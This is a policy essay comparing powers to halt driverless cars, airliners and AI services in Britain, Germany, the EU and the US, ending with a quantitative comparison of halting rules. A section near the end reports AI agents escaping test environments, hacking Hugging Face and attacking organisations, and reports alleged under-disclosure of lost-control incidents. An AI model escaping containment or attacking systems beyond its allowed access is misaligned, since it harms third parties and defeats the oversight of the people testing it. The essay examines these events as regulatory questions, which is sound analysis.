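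Only part of the Act is in force. The rules on passenger permits took effect on 15 May 2026, without the section on civil penalties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government plans to bring in the rest in the second half of 2027. Until then, pilot schemes rely on a 2018 law under which the government lists vehicles that can safely drive themselves, according to its guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026). A scheme without a safety driver needs both a listed vehicle and a legal way to carry passengers, which would normally be the new permit.

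Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving company, began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars have ordinary private hire licences rather than the new permit, and that no company had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, issues private hire licences and can suspend them. If the companies switch to the new permit and remove the drivers, the power to halt the service will pass from the city to the national government.

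#### Suspending a pilot

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the permit scheme for the transport secretary. The draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* gives nine grounds for suspending, withdrawing or changing a permit without the company's consent. They include serious safety concerns, repeated traffic violations and an "unacceptable delay to an emergency worker". The last ground would have been useful to San Francisco's fire department, because it covers a car that blocks a fire engine without hitting anything.

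The DVSA normally has to warn the company and the local authority and consider their responses before it acts. If the case is too urgent for that, it can suspend the permit first and consider their responses afterwards. It can also impose a temporary change, such as a smaller operating area.

In the government's consultation, 102 of the 125 respondents to a question about the urgent procedure supported it. One technology developer warned that an immediate restriction could threaten a company's survival, and asked for a definition of "urgent", a rapid review and a right to appeal in court. The government kept its proposal, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026).

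The developer's concern about the review was reasonable. The DVSA must consider the company's response "as soon as reasonably practicable", while California sets its DMV a fixed deadline for the hearing. A British company can ask for an internal review, but the draft sets no deadline for completing it. The company could still ask a court to review whether the suspension was lawful.

#### Local consent

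British cities can block a taxi-like driverless service, which is the power San Diego asked California for. The government cannot permit such a service without the consent of every taxi licensing authority in the area where it would run. Each authority has six weeks to answer, and the law treats silence, or a refusal without written reasons, as consent. A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the law provides no specific right of appeal against it.

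Once the service has started, the local authority cannot suspend the permit. It can send evidence to the DVSA and object if the agency plans to lift a suspension, but the DVSA decides. One council said in its consultation response that a local authority might consider a case urgent when the transport secretary did not, and that local authorities and the police should be able to stop a service immediately. The government did not adopt this suggestion.

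A cautious city has a reason to refuse a service it can't suspend. Suppose a council thinks a service will probably work well but has a one in five chance of repeatedly blocking ambulances. If the council could suspend the service, it might agree to a trial. Without that power, it has to trust a national agency to act in time, and refusing may look safer.

The pilots' short permits reduce this problem. The first permits will last about 12 to 18 months, and a company that asks to add cars during that time will need the local authority's consent again. A city can therefore stop a bad service from growing, which San Francisco could not do in 2023, but it cannot remove the cars already there.

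The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends transferring the permit power to TfL. The committee also wanted TfL to be able to withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). London suits local control better than most Californian cities because TfL already licenses taxis across Greater London, so a service would not face new rules at every borough boundary. But a city-wide authority can be slow too. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) lists infighting at TfL and a power struggle in City Hall among the causes of the delay.

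#### The full scheme

From 2027, the transport secretary should also be able to suspend a vehicle's authorisation. One authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, so one notice could stop a whole fleet. The Texas DMV, by contrast, interprets its power as applying to individual vehicles. The transport secretary could instead remove only some roads or conditions from the authorisation, much as California removed freeways from Waymo's permit.

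The transport secretary can act if the company breaks a requirement, if the vehicle no longer drives safely and legally everywhere its authorisation covers, or if it commits even one traffic infraction. The secretary can also suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while officials investigate. The order takes effect when the government issues the notice, unless the notice gives a later time. In urgent cases, the government does not have to wait for the company's response before making the order.

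The company can appeal to an independent tribunal. If the government suspended the cars because they ran a red light, the company can win by proving that they did not. If it suspended them only on suspicion, the company has to show that the decision was unreasonable or that the government made a procedural error. This second kind of suspension has to end soon after the inquiry does, unless the government then finds a ground for a new one, but the Act sets no time limit for the inquiry.

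The government will have to record a suspension in a public register as soon as possible. In November 2026, California's restriction on Waymo took six days to become public.

The scheme's main weakness is that it depends on one minister, the transport secretary, whose department is also trying to build the industry. In the foreword to the consultation response, the department's roads minister wrote that safety was the highest priority but also promised "substantial economic opportunity" and more private investment. A transport secretary who has spent two years attracting a company to Britain may find it hard to suspend that company's cars, and no local authority could suspend them instead.

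### Germany: either authority can stop the cars

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving added sections 1d to 1l to its Road Traffic Act. A driverless car needs an operating permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) and an approved operating area. An authority chosen by the state normally approves the area, but the federally owned company that manages the motorways approves areas on them. A taxi route that includes a motorway may therefore need approvals from two bodies.

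A 2022 ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*, requires the KBA to withdraw the operating permit in certain circumstances, including when it cannot rule out a danger to life or limb. No regulator can rule out every danger from a moving car, so in practice the KBA has to decide which dangers are serious enough to require withdrawal. It can suspend the permit while it investigates a well-founded suspicion.

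#### When one approval goes

If the KBA withdraws or suspends the operating permit, the car may not operate on public roads anywhere in Germany, even if the company has an area approval and the state wants the service to continue. The KBA has to tell the area authority about a withdrawal, but the ordinance does not require it to report a suspension. A state could therefore be slow to learn that the permits of cars on its streets have been suspended.

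If a state authority withdraws its approval of an area, the cars can no longer legally drive there, but they keep their federal permit and can continue in other approved areas. For example, Hamburg could stop a service on its own streets without affecting one in Munich.

The state authority also judges different things from the KBA. Before approving an area, it checks whether the roads suit the car and whether the service would endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does. It relies on the federal permit for what the car can do. If it later suspects the software is dangerous everywhere, it can close its own area and send its evidence to the KBA, but it cannot suspend the federal permit.

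A suspension order in Germany may not take effect quickly, because a company's formal challenge normally puts the order on hold until the dispute is resolved. The agency can avoid this delay by ordering immediate enforcement, but it must then explain why the public interest requires the urgency, in addition to justifying the halt itself. The company can still ask a court to restore the delay.

#### Restarting and starting

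Germany gives its regulator more control over a restart than California did in summer 2026. A manufacturer needs the KBA's approval before using a modified car, which presumably includes one with corrected driving software. The KBA can also demand access to the software. A German regulator could have checked Waymo's June fix before the cars returned to freeways. But the same rule could delay a good fix, leaving cars with the old software on the road unless the regulator halts them.

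Having two authorities makes it harder to start a service. When the bill was before parliament in 2021, Germany's upper house, which represents the states, complained that it was unclear which authority would approve operating areas, according to a Bundestag document. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the technology industry association Bitkom was still asking for clearer responsibilities and fewer duplicate checks. The complaint about duplicate checks is reasonable if both authorities examine the same thing, although companies would want fewer approvals anyway.

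European law could make the federal permit less important. The EU can approve a type of driverless car for all member states, though so far only for small series of up to 1,500 vehicles, according to a 2026 overview by the Bundestag's research service. A separate EU procedure handles disputes when one country restricts a product that others accept.

The German and British rules have barely been tested in practice. Neither country appears to have halted a large driverless fleet against another authority's wishes, so the case for either arrangement rests mainly on its legal text. In civil aviation, by contrast, national regulators have publicly disagreed about whether to ground the same aircraft.

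### The Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019

On 10 March 2019, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated it was too high. Investigators had identified MCAS as a problem after the first crash, but in the days after the second, nobody knew for certain whether it was involved again.

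The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, was one of the last major regulators to ground it:

- **11 March.** China ordered its airlines to stop flying the 737 MAX. They had 96 of the roughly 390 in service worldwide. Indonesia also grounded its aircraft. The FAA told other regulators that it still considered the aircraft airworthy.
- **12 March.** Singapore, Australia, Britain, France and Germany barred the aircraft, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then grounded it across Europe. Two Turkish Airlines flights to Britain turned back in mid-air. That evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said there was still "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".
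- **13 March.** Canada barred the aircraft after its experts saw similarities between the two flights in satellite tracking data. A few hours later, the FAA issued an emergency order that grounded it in the United States.

#### Did closeness to Boeing delay the FAA?

The FAA had a reasonable case for waiting, because a crash can have many causes and the flight recorders did not reach the French laboratory that read them until 14 March, after the US order. Regulators in China and Europe did not have the recorder data either. They acted mainly because two nearly new aircraft of the same model had crashed soon after take-off within five months of each other, and they could not rule out a common cause.

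But the FAA knew more about the danger than they did. In December 2018, it had estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and it relied on revised instructions to help pilots cope with a failure. The second crash should have cast serious doubt on that plan.

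The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft after the second crash. One made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another crash was more than 13 times what the agency's guidelines allowed. Senior officials preferred to wait for better data, and the engineer never completed the analysis.

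The law tied the FAA closely to Boeing by letting Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, a system called delegation. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. In 2020, the House Transportation Committee blamed excessive delegation and poor oversight, and found that Boeing had withheld important information.

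This is strong evidence that closeness weakened the original certification, but the evidence that it delayed the grounding is weaker. Grounding the aircraft would have meant admitting that the FAA's certification, and its decision to let the fleet keep flying after the first crash, might have been wrong. Boeing's chief executive had also phoned President Trump on 12 March to vouch for the aircraft. But an agency that habitually waits for data might have waited two days after China's order even without those pressures.

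The longer delay was between the crashes, when no other country grounded the aircraft either. Foreign regulators generally relied on the FAA's certification and on information from the agency and Boeing. Regulators in many countries can correct one agency's mistake only if they have their own evidence, and the second crash gave them evidence that anyone could see.

#### What the foreign groundings changed

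The FAA attributed its reversal to physical evidence from the crash site and better satellite data, not to other countries' grounding orders. The new evidence was real, and Canada had independently found the satellite data persuasive the same day. Still, the groundings had made it much harder to keep the aircraft flying. US airlines could no longer use it on many foreign routes, and if a third had crashed, this time in the United States, the FAA would have had to explain why it had ignored nearly every other major regulator.

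The groundings therefore probably sped up the FAA's decision, although nobody can show that it would have waited longer without them. They also protected passengers in places such as Beijing and Paris from a third crash before the FAA agreed.

#### Returning to service at different times

The countries that had grounded the aircraft separately also decided separately when it could return:

| Authority | When it let the aircraft return |
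|---|---|
| United States | 18 November 2020 |
| Brazil | 25 November 2020 |
| Canada | 20 January 2021 |
| European Union and Britain | 27 January 2021 |
| India | August 2021 |
| China | Approved the changes in December 2021; airlines resumed passenger flights in January 2023 |

The US grounding lasted 20 months. Before 2019, many regulators might have accepted the FAA's approval of a fix with little checking of their own. This time, Canada and EASA ran their own test flights and set some conditions that the FAA had not. Both let pilots switch off a loud stall warning that had gone off by mistake, so it would not distract them in an emergency.

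Separate decisions can also be slow for reasons that have little to do with safety. Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights with the 737 MAX more than two years after the FAA's approval. The pandemic had reduced air travel, and China was also in a trade dispute with the United States and developing a competing airliner. An outsider cannot easily tell how much of the delay came from caution. China's early grounding of the plane still looks right, even if its motives were mixed.

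A US state that wants the same independent check on a driverless fleet's restart needs its own order, because a voluntary pause like Waymo's outside California does not provide that check.

### Why driverless cars are different

Aviation regulators could disagree in an orderly way because they had treaties to rely on. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country controls its own airspace but generally accepts another country's airworthiness certificates if they meet international standards. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country where it was designed has a right to take part. That country's regulator must also share essential safety information with the countries where aircraft of that type are registered.

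Driverless car regulators mostly lack such arrangements. After a crash, no treaty requires the local regulator to share its findings with every country where the same software is in use. Britain's Act will help a little once the relevant part is in force. The transport secretary will then be able to demand information from a company to pass to a foreign regulator that has similar duties and has asked for it. The foreign regulator has to know enough to ask, so this power will be more useful for investigations than for first warnings.

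Grounding aircraft is also simpler in some ways. A grounded plane is usually parked at an airport, out of the way, and passengers on a cancelled 737 MAX flight could normally take another airliner with an excellent safety record. An early halt is therefore easier to justify for an aircraft than for a driverless car with an equally uncertain fault.

US states cannot ground an airliner that the FAA considers safe, so the outside pressure on the FAA had to come from other countries. Most of Waymo's cars are in the United States, so few foreign regulators could put similar pressure on NHTSA. If NHTSA were slow to react to a dangerous fleet, the states would have to act first, as China, Europe and Canada did when they grounded the 737 MAX in 2019. The states would also have to keep the cars off the road for longer, because NHTSA, unlike the FAA, could not follow with an immediate national order.

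## Halting AI systems delivered over the internet

A regulator that halts driverless cars or airliners controls the roads or airspace they use. But chatbots and software agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) can run in a data centre on another continent. In Europe and the United States, a company generally doesn't need a permit to release one, so a regulator has no permit to suspend. It has to find a law the company has broken, and then someone who can carry out the order to stop.

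### Three points of control

The company that runs a chatbot can quickly withdraw it from everyone, because every answer comes from the company's servers. The company can also block it in one country by refusing connections that appear to come from there, much as Waymo controls where its cars drive.

A national authority can forbid a service in its own territory, but it usually relies on the company to block local users. If the company refuses, the authority can turn to businesses within its reach, such as app stores and internet providers. People can still get around a national block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to make their connection appear to come from abroad.

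Neither kind of halt works on a model that people have already downloaded. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Some companies publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the company's help.

| Point of control | What a halt can stop | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| The company's servers | The service everywhere, or in chosen countries | Copies of the model that other people hold |
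| Access within a country | Most ordinary use there | Use abroad, and use by people who disguise their location |
| Published weights | New downloads from the company's own page | Every copy that somebody has already downloaded |

EU lawmakers acknowledged this limit in July 2026, when they banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. If users get around a system's safeguards, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the company to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether the release was open source. A government can still prosecute people who make the images, but it cannot order the company to retrieve every copy of the model.

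Stopping a chatbot is physically easier than stopping a fleet of driverless cars, because no vehicles have to be cleared from the road. Stopping an agent can cause more problems. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave staff unable to use either the old system or the new one.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT exposed some users' payment details and conversation titles. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

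The Garante used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on the use of personal data. ChatGPT could not serve Italians without processing their data, so the limit worked as a ban. OpenAI complied by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

Besides the leak, the authority objected to how OpenAI had used people's data to train its algorithms and to false information that ChatGPT gave about people. ChatGPT also had no age check, although OpenAI intended it only for people over 13, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

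The Garante's president issued the order alone under an urgent procedure, and the full panel ratified it on 8 April. By then OpenAI had met the panel by video and asked it to lift the order. On 11 April, the panel set out nine requirements in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante Privacy, 2023) and agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met seven of them by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain publicly how it used personal data for training, let people object to that use, and ask users in Italy for their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, 29 days after the order.

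These conditions were much easier to check than the one California set for Waymo's return to freeways. An official can see whether a website has an objection form, but cannot tell by looking at a car whether it will stay out of closed lanes. Some of the conditions were weak, however. The age check relied on the age the user typed in, so a ten-year-old could get past it by lying. OpenAI had until 31 May to propose a stronger check and until 30 September to start introducing it.

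OpenAI also did not have to make ChatGPT accurate before the halt ended, although inaccuracy was one of the problems that had prompted it. The company had to let people correct false information about themselves or, if correction was technically impossible, have their data erased. This was a sensible compromise, because nobody knew how to stop a chatbot from making false statements, and requiring accuracy would have kept ChatGPT out of Italy indefinitely.

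No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, although the same privacy law applied across the EU. Spain opened an investigation, and the national authorities set up a joint task force on 13 April. For four weeks, ChatGPT was legally available in France but not in neighbouring Italy.

### Italy's order on DeepSeek

The Garante acted faster in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that had just become popular worldwide. It asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China, according to Garante Privacy's *IA*. It sent these questions on 28 January, according to datenschutz-notizen's *Italian data protection authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*, and imposed a ban two days later.

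DeepSeek had replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer completely insufficient in its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores, but people in Italy could still reach the website, and the Garante concluded that DeepSeek was offering them a service. The privacy law therefore applied.

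| | ChatGPT, 2023 | DeepSeek, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR power to limit the use of data, imposed temporarily | The same power, imposed as a "definitive" limit |
| Speed | Ten days after the data leak | Two days after the Garante's questions |
| Company's response | Blocked Italian users and negotiated | Denied that EU law applied |
| Other EU authorities | Spain investigated; a joint task force began work | Ireland asked for information; Berlin later reported the app to Apple and Google |

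The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). However, a company that denies a regulator's authority might not obey its orders. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection authority reported DeepSeek's apps to Apple and Google as illegal content. App stores can make a service harder to get even if its owner won't cooperate, but they cannot close its website.

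DeepSeek also publishes its weights. An Italian company could download the model and run it on a computer in Milan without sending any data to China, so the ban on DeepSeek's own service suited the Garante's privacy concerns well. It would have been a poor response to a model that gave dangerous medical advice, because the downloaded copies would give the same advice.

Italy could act alone in both cases because neither company had a main office in the EU. When a company has one, the privacy regulator in that country normally takes the lead. OpenAI put an Irish subsidiary in charge of its European users' data in February 2024, so Ireland now leads on ChatGPT. In an emergency, Italy could still restrict the service in its own territory for up to three months, or longer if it obtained a further decision at EU level. This arrangement spares a company from answering to 27 regulators, but also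 lets it influence which one takes the lead by choosing where to put its main office.

### How the AI Act settles disagreements

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a procedure for when one country wants to halt an AI system and another disagrees. The Act applies to AI sold or offered in the EU, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). DeepSeek would therefore find it no easier to argue under this law that it did not operate in Italy.

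A national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale comply with the law, starts the procedure. When the authority has good reason to think that an AI system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the company to correct the system or take it off the market. The company has at most 15 working days to comply, and the authority can set a shorter deadline, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*.

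For example, a company might use another company's model to offer a counselling chatbot in Italy and France. The chatbot tells vulnerable users that it is a human therapist. On 5 February 2027, the Italian authority finds that this breaks the Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI. The company does nothing, and France thinks a ban would be excessive. The table shows the latest dates if Italy gives the company the full 15 working days, and the shorter periods that would apply if the chatbot did something the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating users into seriously harming themselves.

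| Step | Breach of the disclosure rule | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company's deadline to correct the chatbot | 26 February | 26 February |
| Italy imposes a provisional ban and notifies the other countries and the Commission | 1 March | 1 March |
| Deadline for France or the European Commission to object | 1 June (three months) | 31 March (30 days) |
| If either objects, deadline for the Commission to decide | 1 September (six months from notification) | 30 April (60 days from notification) |

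Italy's ban stays in force while the others decide. If neither the Commission nor any other country objects in time, the ban counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must also restrict the chatbot. If France objects, the Commission consults Italy and the company and then decides for everyone. If it upholds the ban, the other countries must act too; otherwise Italy must lift it.

The country that wants the halt therefore benefits when other authorities stay silent. That is a good default for a dangerous system, but a mistaken ban could spread across the EU because 26 other authorities were too busy to examine it. In Britain's driverless taxi scheme, the company benefits when a local authority stays silent.

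US states have no similar way to settle a disagreement about a driverless fleet, so California and Arizona could reach opposite conclusions about the same software and never have to reconcile them. The European procedure eventually produces one answer, but people in France could keep using the chatbot for six months after Italy banned it. If the Commission wrongly rejected the ban, Italy could no longer protect its residents under this procedure. In 2019, by contrast, nobody could make China let the Boeing 737 MAX back into its airspace.

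Under Article 80 of the Act, a national authority can also examine whether a company has wrongly classified a product as low-risk and, if it has, require the company to follow the stricter rules. If the company does not comply, the authority can ban the product and start the same process of notification and objection.

### What applies in December 2026

The halting procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but many of the rules it is meant to enforce do not apply yet. The July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight.

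- **Prohibited practices:** most of the bans have applied since February 2025. The bans on non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material started on 2 December 2026.
- **Transparency:** the rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI has applied since August 2026.
- **High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring:** the main requirements start on 2 December 2027.
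- **AI in regulated products, such as medical devices:** the main requirements start on 2 August 2028.

A national authority could therefore use the procedure today against the fake therapist, but not against a hiring tool whose only fault was poor risk management. Even after December 2027, the high-risk requirements will generally not apply to a system already on the market unless its maker significantly changes its design. The procedure will not cover driverless cars either, because the Act leaves them mostly to the EU's vehicle rules.

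The amendment also moved oversight of the best-known chatbots from national authorities to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. If the same company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, only the AI Office can enforce the Act against that company. The office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include AI used in critical infrastructure and by law enforcement agencies.

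Italy could still take action against an Italian bank that used ChatGPT in a way that broke the Act. But if Italy thought ChatGPT itself broke the Act, it could only send the AI Office a request with its reasons and evidence. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In 2023, the Garante ordered a halt ten days after the leak, and ChatGPT was back in Italy within six weeks of the leak.

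A single supervisor makes sense for a service that works the same way everywhere, and a small country may not have the staff to examine a leading AI model. With a single supervisor, though, a slow or reluctant AI Office could delay action in 27 countries. The Office must notify a country's national authority before restricting a system there, but it doesn't need the authority's consent.

Because the amended Act expressly leaves the GDPR intact, the Garante could still use its privacy powers against a chatbot even if Italy's market surveillance authority could no longer act. But if the problem was that the chatbot helped people build weapons, privacy law would be an odd basis for halting it.

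### The power to withdraw a model

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies often build into their own products. *Article 93* lets it request that a company take measures to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company.

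Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that does not comply with such a request. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply before imposing a fine.

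The same regulation lets the Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based only on a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination.

This resembles the summary suspension that California's DMV can order, but the DMV can act on an imminent hazard even if the company has broken no rule, while the Commission has to identify a likely breach of the Act. If a model turned out to be dangerous in a way its maker could not have foreseen despite a proper assessment, the Commission might struggle to justify an emergency order.

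A company could also challenge the emergency power. The AI Act lets the Commission request measures, but the Commission added interim orders in its own procedural rules. The Commission could argue that a power to order withdrawal is useless if using it takes too long, but a court might answer that only the legislature can grant the power to issue interim orders.

Withdrawing a model can also affect far more people than withdrawing one chatbot. If a thousand European businesses had built products on the model, they would all have to find a replacement, including those whose products had nothing to do with the danger. The Commission could avoid some of this harm by restricting only certain uses or requiring better safeguards.

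### When the danger comes from a test

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

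The Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some lawyers had already questioned the Act's reach in October. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

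The text of the Act partly supports each side. It requires companies with the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, which supports the Commission's position. The exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". But the Act defines that as a deliberate test outside the laboratory, so an agent's escape from an isolated environment does not qualify.

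Much could depend on which models the companies were testing. If a model was already on sale in the EU, its maker can hardly say that the test came before its release. OpenAI has a better argument if the agents used only unreleased models. The Commission would then probably have to show that the company had neglected a duty attached to models it already sold.

Even if the Commission wins this argument, its power to withdraw a model from the market does little to address the danger. A company could stop selling a model in Europe and keep testing it in an American data centre, and an agent that escaped from there could still attack a European hospital. The Commission could fine the company afterwards, but to prevent the attack, somebody would have to control the test.

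### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to do that through the courts. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in which about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI had told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

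California's suit asks the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove what the state calls a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights the whole community shares. The judge could require better-isolated tests or closer monitoring while leaving ChatGPT online. A broader order could delay new models until OpenAI had those safeguards, but the state would have to persuade the judge that narrower measures were not enough.

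OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first argument is a weak defence, because a dangerous practice does not become safe when competitors share it. The second matters more, because a judge is less likely to order changes that the company has already made.

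California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted each person OpenAI misled as a separate violation. For safety, the order to change practices matters more than the penalties.

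Lawsuits are slow. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, and a final judgment could take years. The state could ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, but it would have to convince a judge that waiting was too dangerous. The DMV took only six days to bar Waymo from freeways because it could issue the order itself.

### The federal effort to displace state AI laws

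In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told officials to identify state laws they considered too burdensome, threatened some states' broadband funding, and called for a bill in Congress to replace conflicting state laws with a national framework. The order said the bill should not displace certain kinds of state law, including otherwise lawful child safety protections.

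An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a court ruling, or a regulation that a federal agency has legal authority to issue. The threat to funding can still discourage a state from passing or enforcing a law. It did not stop California, or the at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to children and adults who used ChatGPT.

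California's suit would also be harder to displace than a law specific to AI. It relies on general rules against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to paint manufacturers as well as OpenAI. A court challenge to a state AI law would not affect those rules. Congress could still pass a law broad enough to block their use against AI companies. As with the SELF DRIVE Act, that law's effect would depend on what its savings clause left to the states.

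The case for a national framework is stronger for chatbots than for driverless taxis. A company can easily keep a car off one state's freeways, but it may have only one programme for training and testing its chatbots worldwide. If California required one kind of test environment and New York required another, the company might have to satisfy both for every model. A federal standard would avoid that.

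But a federal standard would not by itself give anyone the power to stop a dangerous model quickly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices, but like California it has to build a case and persuade a judge. If Congress blocked the states' suits without creating a faster federal power, halting a dangerous chatbot would depend even more on the company that runs it.

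## Choosing who may halt and who must agree

Legislators who do not want to rely on a company to stop its own system have to choose which authorities can order a halt and how many of them must agree. If any one of them can act alone, dangerous systems are more likely to be stopped, but one mistaken official can also halt a safe system. Requiring unanimity makes mistaken halts rare but lets one hesitant or captured authority keep a dangerous system running.

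### How many should have to agree

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares funding a project if either of two people approves it with funding it only if both do. Requiring both approvals keeps out more bad projects but also rejects more good ones. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the comparison to committees of any size in which some minimum number of members must agree.

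The same reasoning applies to halts. Suppose three authorities watch a fleet and each decides independently whether to halt it. Each would halt a dangerous system 60% of the time and wrongly halt a safe one 5% of the time. Nobody has measured these rates for real regulators, so the numbers only illustrate how the rules compare.

If any one authority may halt a system, a dangerous system keeps running only when all three miss the danger. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so this rule halts about 94% of dangerous systems. If two must agree, the share falls to 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³, or about 65%. Replacing 60% with 5% in the same calculations gives the share of safe systems that each rule would halt.

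| Rule | Dangers caught | Safe systems stopped | Dangers caught if one authority never halts | Safe systems stopped if one authority always halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one may halt | 94% | 14% | 84% | 100% |
| Two must agree | 65% | 0.7% | 36% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 22% | 0.01% | 0% | 0.3% |

The last two columns show the effects of capture. An authority captured by the company never orders a halt. This does little harm under the any-one rule, because the other two can still act, but it makes a halt impossible if all three must agree. An authority captured by the company's rivals might halt everything. The any-one rule doesn't protect against that, but the two-of-three rule limits the damage.

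Which rule is best depends on how much harm each mistake does. If 100 of 1,000 systems were dangerous, the any-one rule would catch about 94 of them and stop 128 of the 900 safe ones. The two-of-three rule would catch 65 dangerous systems and stop about seven safe ones. The any-one rule therefore catches about 29 more dangerous systems but also stops about 122 more safe ones. It is the better rule if missing a dangerous system does more than about 4.2 times as much harm as stopping a safe one.

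Requiring all three to agree is much harder to justify. Compared with the two-of-three rule, it would avoid about six needless halts but miss 43 more dangers. That is worthwhile only if a missed danger does less than about a seventh as much harm as a needless halt, which is very unlikely for a fleet that might kill someone.

The threshold of 4.2 also depends on how common dangerous systems are. If only one system in 100 were dangerous, the threshold would rise to about 47, because nearly every extra halt would be needless. If a serious incident had just happened and the system was as likely to be dangerous as safe, the threshold would fall to about 0.5. A legislature could therefore let any one authority halt a system after a serious incident, but require more authorities to agree when the concern is only general.

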